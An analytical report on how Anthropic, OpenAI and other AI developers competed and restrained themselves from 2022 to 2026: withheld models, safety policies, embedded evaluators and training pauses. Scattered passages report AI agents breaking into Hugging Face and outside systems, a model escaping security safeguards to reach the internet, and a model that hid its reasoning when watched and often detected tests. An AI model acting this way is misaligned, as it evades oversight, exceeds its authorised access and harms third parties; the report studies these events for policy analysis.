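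### The first Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic did not announce the decision to withhold Claude at the time. Rivals could tell from its research papers that it could build such an assistant, but not that it was keeping a working one off the market, so they had little restraint to respond to.

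OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had worried that other companies would release chatbots first. If so, they were in something like an assurance game, and Anthropic's restraint could not ease their worry because Anthropic had kept quiet about it.

Google had also been cautious. It had shown a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 without opening it to the public, and two of the engineers behind it left to found a chatbot company. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than they would a start-up's. By January, the technology was no safer, but Google had much more to lose by waiting, and according to The New York Times it was planning to accept more risk and speed up its internal reviews. It announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened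 it to the public in March.

Anthropic held Claude back in the summer of 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. This restraint didn't prevent a commercial race, and Anthropic started that race behind OpenAI. The restraint may have delayed the race by a few months, because a launch in the summer of 2022 might have set it off earlier.

### What Anthropic held back in 2026

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. In tests, the model independently found and exploited zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general release, largely because of these skills, although its written safety policy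 did not require it to withhold the model.

Anthropic instead gave Mythos to organisations that could use it for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and reports that more than 40 other organisations had access. The terms limited use to cybersecurity. Google competes with Anthropic, so at least one rival could see some of what the model could do.

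Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. It said that releasing a Mythos-level model to everyone would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same new model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

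Anthropic had said on 2 June that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, says Fable 5 does not answer any prompts about security, biology or chemistry, so Anthropic may have avoided the problem by giving up precision. The general release therefore ended Anthropic's restraint for most uses, but not for the one that had prompted it. Soon afterwards Anthropic suspended access to both models because the US government ordered it to, and it later restored access.

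On 21 October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February, did not make them generally available until June, and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He added that simply releasing the model would have been "much more economically rational". He was replying on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's record (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The blogger thezvi reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

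Fifteen weeks passed between 24 February and 9 June, but the February version was an early one, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to test and prepare it anyway. Anthropic disclosed on 7 April that it was holding the model back, so rivals had nine weeks of restraint to respond to. Those nine weeks used up about a third of Anthropic's lead if it was six months, or about half if it was four.

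### How much time defenders gained

*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance counts flaws of all kinds and gives a lower rate of 6 per cent, with 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it.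 For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

But Fable 5 came with limits on hacking, so the defenders' head start did not necessarily end in June. It would end when attackers could get a similar model without those limits. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Four months later, Constantin reports, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, defenders with access from the start had about six months. Anthropic's restraint made this head start possible, but its length depended on how quickly rivals caught up.

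Amodei says that many companies secured their systems in that time. The Firefox figures support his claim for large organisations with their own engineers. The maintainers' backlog suggests that repairs to much open-source software were limited by the number of people available to make them, so a longer delay would have helped only as fast as those people could work.

### How much ground rivals gained

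Anthropic's lead in April depended on the task. The table compares Mythos Preview with the leading models from OpenAI and Google, using percentage scores from Anthropic's system card as reproduced in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
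| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 82.0 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Competition mathematics (USAMO 2026) | 97.6 | 95.2 | 74.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 94.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

The advantage was large in software engineering but negligible on science questions, where all three models scored near the top of the scale. Commentators disagreed about its overall size. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports Ramez Naam's calculation that Mythos put Anthropic narrowly ahead of OpenAI on a broad index of capability, after a period when it had been well behind. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the calculation meant much.

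There is better evidence of a gap in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on two simulated networks that take many steps to break into. Anthropic cites the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to get through both from start to finish. No model the institute had tested earlier, from any company, had done so, but this gives little indication of how soon a rival's model would.

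Meta released its Muse Spark model on 8 April, a day after the Mythos announcement, which was too soon for Meta to have built or even scheduled the release in response. R&D World reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on a general index, behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both scored 57, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic was then selling, which scored 53. But withholding Mythos did help Meta, OpenAI and Google in one way, because their customers were comparing their models with Opus 4.6 instead of Mythos.

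Anthropic limited this advantage by continuing to sell other models. It released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 before Fable 5. When Fable 5 came out, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that the model beat competing OpenAI and Google DeepMind models on every benchmark. Anthropic may have given up part of its lead, but by its own measurements it was still ahead in June.

Withholding Mythos also set Anthropic back less in research than in sales. Its engineers could use the model from February, and the delay helped OpenAI's and Google's research only through any extra revenue those companies earned. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a similar distinction a month after Amodei's X post, linking to that post as an example of giving up revenue or part of a "commercial lead". A rival that wanted to overtake Anthropic technically therefore had little reason to see the delay as an opportunity.

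### Whether rivals copied the limits on access

About a week after the Mythos announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* described restricted release as the beginning of a trend. OpenAI had hinted at a separate cybersecurity product, and its officials said they would also limit it to a small group of partners.

OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it had other reasons to choose the same limits. A company that sells a hacking tool to the general public can expect lawsuits and objections from governments, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI had also restricted GPT-2 seven years earlier, so it did not need to get the idea from Anthropic. Imitation would be much more likely if evidence showed that OpenAI had planned a wider release before 7 April and then narrowed it.

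Amodei believes that companies copy one another's good practices. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he writes, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Rivals would then have a selfish reason to match Anthropic's restraint, since they would otherwise lose recruits. But he names no company that restricted a model for this reason, and he has an interest in the claim, because it justifies building the most advanced models in order to influence others.

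Some rivals could not copy the limits without changing their business. A developer that lets people download its models cannot decide afterwards who uses them or for what. GLM-5.3's developer would have had to stop offering its models, or at least this one, for download, and it would have lost users to other developers of downloadable models. Anthropic's restraint did not reduce what such a company would lose by holding back.

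### Announcing what rivals cannot have

When a developer announces a new capability, competitors learn that the capability is within reach, which can be the most valuable information they get. Suppose a rival would have to spend 10 to train a much larger model. Success would be worth 20 if nobody else were selling such a model and 12 if somebody were. The rival thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of success, so it expects a return of at most 8, which is less than the cost, and does not try. If a competitor announces that it has succeeded, the rival's estimate of its own chance might rise to 80 per cent.

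The rival's next move depends on whether the competitor also sells its model. If it does, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 12, or 9.6, and the rival still stays out. If the competitor keeps the model off the market, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16, and the rival goes ahead. In this constructed example, announcing a model but withholding it gives the rival more reason to go ahead than either releasing it or keeping quiet, because the rival learns that success is likely while the market is still open.

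Releasing a model can also encourage rivals, because they can study it and train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. If that raised the chance of success to 90 per cent, the attempt would be worth 10.8 even against a competitor already selling, and the rival would go ahead. Withholding Mythos denied most companies this help. Withholding a model also encourages rivals less if they expect the delay to be short, as they had reason to by late May, when Anthropic was promising a wide release within weeks.

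OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 made copying it more attractive. A student's copy made the news because OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to publish. Few people would have been interested if they could already download the original. OpenAI had also published most of what a copier needed. Anthropic was more careful with Mythos in 2026, attributing its gains to advances by human researchers at the company but keeping the details secret. Competitors therefore learned that a large improvement was possible, but not exactly how to achieve it.

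The announcement probably did not change OpenAI's plans much, because OpenAI was already working on Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud to Big Technology as a newly trained base model that could solve much harder problems. A smaller or more hesitant company might have learned more from the announcement, particularly if it doubted that larger models were still worth the money.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that knowing the model existed also gave people a reason to steal it. A thief who copied the model could have used its hacking skills without any limits, and the defenders' head start would have ended at once. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying it, but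 the episode suggests that how well withholding a model protects people depends on the developer's own security.

### Whether the delay was marketing

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings sell its products. It traces a pattern from GPT-2, when Amodei led the research team at OpenAI, to Mythos and beyond, and notes that in 2026 each warning fell close to a product launch or a financing event. It concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic launches something almost every month and raises money several times a year, so almost any statement it makes will fall close to one or the other.

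Withholding Mythos did not deter investors. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of May that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. But Anthropic's sales to businesses were growing fast and its coding tool was spreading in the same months, so the rise can't be credited to Mythos alone.

The claim that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated the danger has not held up well. At the time, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the company had given no rate of false alarms and had not compared Mythos with existing flaw-finding tools. Anthropic later answered the first point in part. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos had rated as serious. They judged 91 per cent to be real flaws, but only 62 per cent to be as serious as Mythos had estimated. Mozilla's repairs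 and the British tests also point to a real capability. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, describes the withholding of GPT-2 as a response to general unease about what the model might do, whereas Mythos could have given attackers usable flaws in nearly all major software.

A more plausible doubt is that the delay cost Anthropic little. According to R&D World, a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision. Anthropic's chatbot had been unavailable more than 1 per cent of the time over the previous 90 days, and the company had just stopped subscribers from running some outside software on their plans. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to millions of people in April, it gave up less revenue than Amodei's account implies. It committed up to $100 million in free use to the partners, but this also introduced a new product to some of the world's largest software buyers.

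Rivals care more about how much a delay would hurt their business than about why another company delayed. A delay that brings publicity and eases a shortage is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but rivals are more willing to copy a delay that does them little harm. If limited release impresses customers and investors, a competitor can adopt it without caring about safety, and will probably abandon it when a large sale is at stake.

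Anthropic has not yet shown what it would do in that position. It released the first Claude when ChatGPT already dominated the market, and it released Fable 5 while it still claimed to be ahead.

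## Voluntary safety policies at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which concerned a single model, a safety policy covers models that don't exist yet. In it, the company says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, including when it will stop. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of this kind from a major AI developer.

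### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and counted only harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. For each level, Anthropic specified how it would protect a model from theft and what safeguards the model needed before release.

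In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic also committed to pause scaling (the training of more powerful models) or delay deployment "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". A rival racing ahead would not be enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. The policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

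The promise added little burden at first, because the measures for level 2 overlapped with ones that Anthropic had already promised the White House that July. The burden could grow much larger later. Anthropic had not yet written the measures for level 4 when it announced the policy, and it warned that they might require solutions to unsolved research problems. The policy was also easy to change. Anthropic described it from the start as a framework that would evolve, and the main penalty for weakening a promise would be damage to the company's reputation.

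### Whether rivals followed Anthropic or their governments

OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023. OpenAI committed not to release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, or further develop one whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

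OpenAI published a safety policy within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so within eight, but both were also under pressure from governments. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies under headings that included "responsible capability scaling". That October, OpenAI said it was already working on a policy. The research group ARC Evals, now an independent nonprofit called METR, was also promoting the idea to developers and had helped Anthropic with its version. OpenAI might have written something similar even if Anthropic had published nothing.

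The later dates fit the government explanation even better. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. It would be odd for all four to wait more than 16 months and then act almost together if they were responding to Anthropic.

Anthropic may still have influenced other companies indirectly, through governments. Officials can more easily ask for a practice that one company has already adopted, and Anthropic had made a promise to stop, tied to danger thresholds, eight months before the companies at Seoul did. Most likely, government requests determined when most companies published their policies, while Anthropic and METR influenced what they wrote. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind can say what those two companies would have written without that influence.

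Not every company that signed the Seoul commitments followed through. METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, was not among them even though it had signed. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework regardless of what their rivals do, but it lets them decide most of what the framework contains.

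### The race to the top

Amodei regards the spread of safety practices as a large part of the reason for Anthropic to exist. He argues that a careful company can reduce the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own. Competitors can use the safety techniques it publishes, and its detailed analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry. Its practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". His main evidence is that recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and he says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

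The fear of losing recruits is more likely to make a rival copy a practice if the practice costs little. Suppose that copying it would win a company 20 recruits a year, each worth $2 million more to the company than the person it would otherwise hire, for a total of $40 million a year. The company would gain by copying a written policy and a testing team that together cost $15 million. It would need to win 500 such recruits to make up for a delay that cost $1 billion in sales.

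Recruits can reward only what they can see, so a company may gain as much by adopting a practice in name as by carrying it out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Mowshowitz's main objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to better practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also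 points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place, though with somewhat less influence.

The history of the safety policies supports Mowshowitz on this last point. When Anthropic published the first one in 2023, OpenAI had the stronger model and far more users. If Anthropic influenced its rivals' policies, it did so while it was behind. However, it had help from governments and METR, and a practice that governments weren't requesting might need a more powerful advocate. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz measures how much influence Anthropic gains by leading or how much it accelerates its rivals, and the argument depends on which is larger.

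### Promises that depend on rivals

In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote about competitors to its safety policy. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to act. In March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

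Google DeepMind added similar wording to its framework in February 2025. It recommended certain safeguards to the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only some developers applied them. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI followed on 15 April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

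The companies' reasoning is sound for some dangers. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success with help from any unguarded model and a 1 per cent chance without it. If every other developer guards its models, OpenAI's safeguards lower the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If one rival has released an unguarded model, the risk is 10 per cent whatever OpenAI does, so the companies' safeguards are strategic complements. The argument is weaker for models that might escape their developers' control, because each such model adds its own danger.

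These clauses also mean that one careless developer can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. In Polborn's model of a risky race, competitors have no reason to be more careful than the least careful among them, and a company that invokes its clause follows much the same reasoning. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

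Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its unconditional promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separated the commitments Anthropic would keep regardless of what others did from its recommendations for the whole industry. The commitments included regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals. The strictest safeguards were among the recommendations. Anthropic would still delay development if it judged the danger serious, but Semafor reported that it would not do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

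Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said that any developer would need a government's help to meet some of the higher security standards.

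Formal models give this argument some support. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with an equal rival needs a far greater fear of losing control of the technology to pause alone than to join a rival's pause. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The change since then was that its models had come closer to the point where keeping the promise would require a large sacrifice. The original promise is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would ever have accepted a long pause while others raced, though the company did rewrite the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it.

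Anthropic and OpenAI chose different conditions, so a rival can affect them in different ways. A rival that guards its own models well can prevent OpenAI from invoking its clause, however fast the rival develops them. Anthropic's condition depends on its lead. Even a careful rival can end Anthropic's duty to delay by speeding up, and it can bring the duty back by slowing down enough to increase that lead. That gives a rival some reason for restraint, but only if it knows how Anthropic measures the lead. Amodei later put the lead in early 2026 at several months, and it was up to Anthropic to decide whether that was significant.

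### Outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic again made a commitment before its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities, Amodei (2026) promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

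Evaluators inside each company could make conditional restraint easier. Companies cannot see each other's training, but the evaluators could tell rivals whether a company had slowed down without revealing its technical secrets.

Within hours of Amodei's pledge, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do likewise. He also offered "employee-like access", which, together with the timing, is strong evidence that he was responding to Anthropic. He had another reason to welcome outsiders. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details had alarmed the field. But the break-in was already two months old when Altman made his pledge.

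The White House took up a weaker version of the idea. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, have outsiders assess it, and give a committee of its board oversight of the whole system. The clause on outsiders calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not mention employee-like access (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. A company could therefore honour the accord and still do much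 less than Altman had pledged.

Anthropic was the first to give an outside evaluator employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and internal tools, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they could publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access for Anthropic's evaluators, with METR alone at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was at the lowest and needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

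OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research would look for signs that models were covertly working against their developers, Transluce would review OpenAI's own tests, and METR would study OpenAI's largest training run that used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, would mainly help OpenAI's researchers. The table compares the terms for three of the teams. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

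| Team | Length of stay | Main limit on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Anthropic can remove confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Nothing learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

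Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the teams seemed free to talk to its staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself described METR's work as less extensive than METR had proposed. Even so, the programme goes well beyond OpenAI's earlier arrangement, which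 gave three outside researchers six days on site after the July break-in.

OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he takes this as a sign that the company was retreating from it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI says only that the work supports those commitments. Altman's pledge was probably a response to Anthropic. OpenAI's subsequent actions were closer to what the White House had asked for.

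Competition also limited what the public learned from the deeper access at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". CNA had listed customer data, privileged information and certain details of model design as areas for redaction, whereas METR wrote that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment. An evaluator in this position can still tell rivals whether a company is keeping a promise, but those rivals must trust its judgment.

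By early December, METR had been working inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, and Transluce's team was due to begin at OpenAI. As far as published announcements show, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only signatories of the accord that had named embedded evaluators. Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had also given METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) months before Amodei's essay. At a meeting on 3 December, all the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If Google or Meta admits evaluators in the following weeks, that deadline will be as good an explanation as Anthropic's example.

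### What rivals copied and what they made conditional

A dozen companies published safety policies, which require a developer to maintain a testing team and risk some embarrassment if it breaks its own rules. A long pause is riskier because the developer could fall behind its rivals. Anthropic's promise to pause was unconditional only until its models came close to triggering it, and by then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made some of their own safeguards depend on what other developers did. OpenAI matched the parts of a rival's arrangement with evaluators that recruits and journalists could easily see, but not the free access to staff and internal messages, which might have exposed OpenAI's secrets.

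Some fairly costly measures did spread without conditions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI applied comparable safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks. The safeguards include filters that cost money to run and block some legitimate questions, but both companies could keep selling their models. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, since its models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time and its own policy already called for such safeguards.

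The conditions a company writes into its safety policy do not reliably predict what it will do. Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, it announced that it was withholding its Mythos model, although its new policy did not require this. A rival relying on that policy would have expected less restraint than Anthropic showed that spring.

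## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in the late summer of 2026, and Anthropic postponed training its next model that autumn. Both also asked for common rules that would slow their competitors. Stopping training delays a company's next model, so a rival that keeps going can gain technical ground as well as customers. A company that only withholds a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can still use it for research.

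### From the employees' letter to the November essays

More than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* dated to the end of July. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask any company to stop. It sought the means to slow down later, when AI systems might be doing AI research with little human help. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

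OpenAI's first pause came after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July and its new model, Astra, turned out to be extremely good at hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez adds that the testers were unable to judge the model's safety, but that OpenAI released it anyway.

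Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The company said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage, and he asked every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to them. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not ask them to stop training.

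Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei, while President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes.

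OpenAI's second pause was broader, and by 25 September it covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. Business Standard reported that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

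Anthropic disclosed its delay more quietly. In its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, it told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

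On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He gave the delay a second purpose, which was to improve alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he said no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

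He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to help make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Later that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but announced no new pause.

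| Restraint | Stated reason | What stopped | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Tighter security and more tests |
| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
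| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Public release planned for October | None reported |
| Anthropic, November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | Inadequate detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Better detection |
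| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Risk of runaway self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days from the end of training |

### What the companies gave up

Neither company has put a figure on its loss. OpenAI says only that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks may now bring as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

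The real loss is probably smaller. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company can also use some of the idle computers to serve customers.

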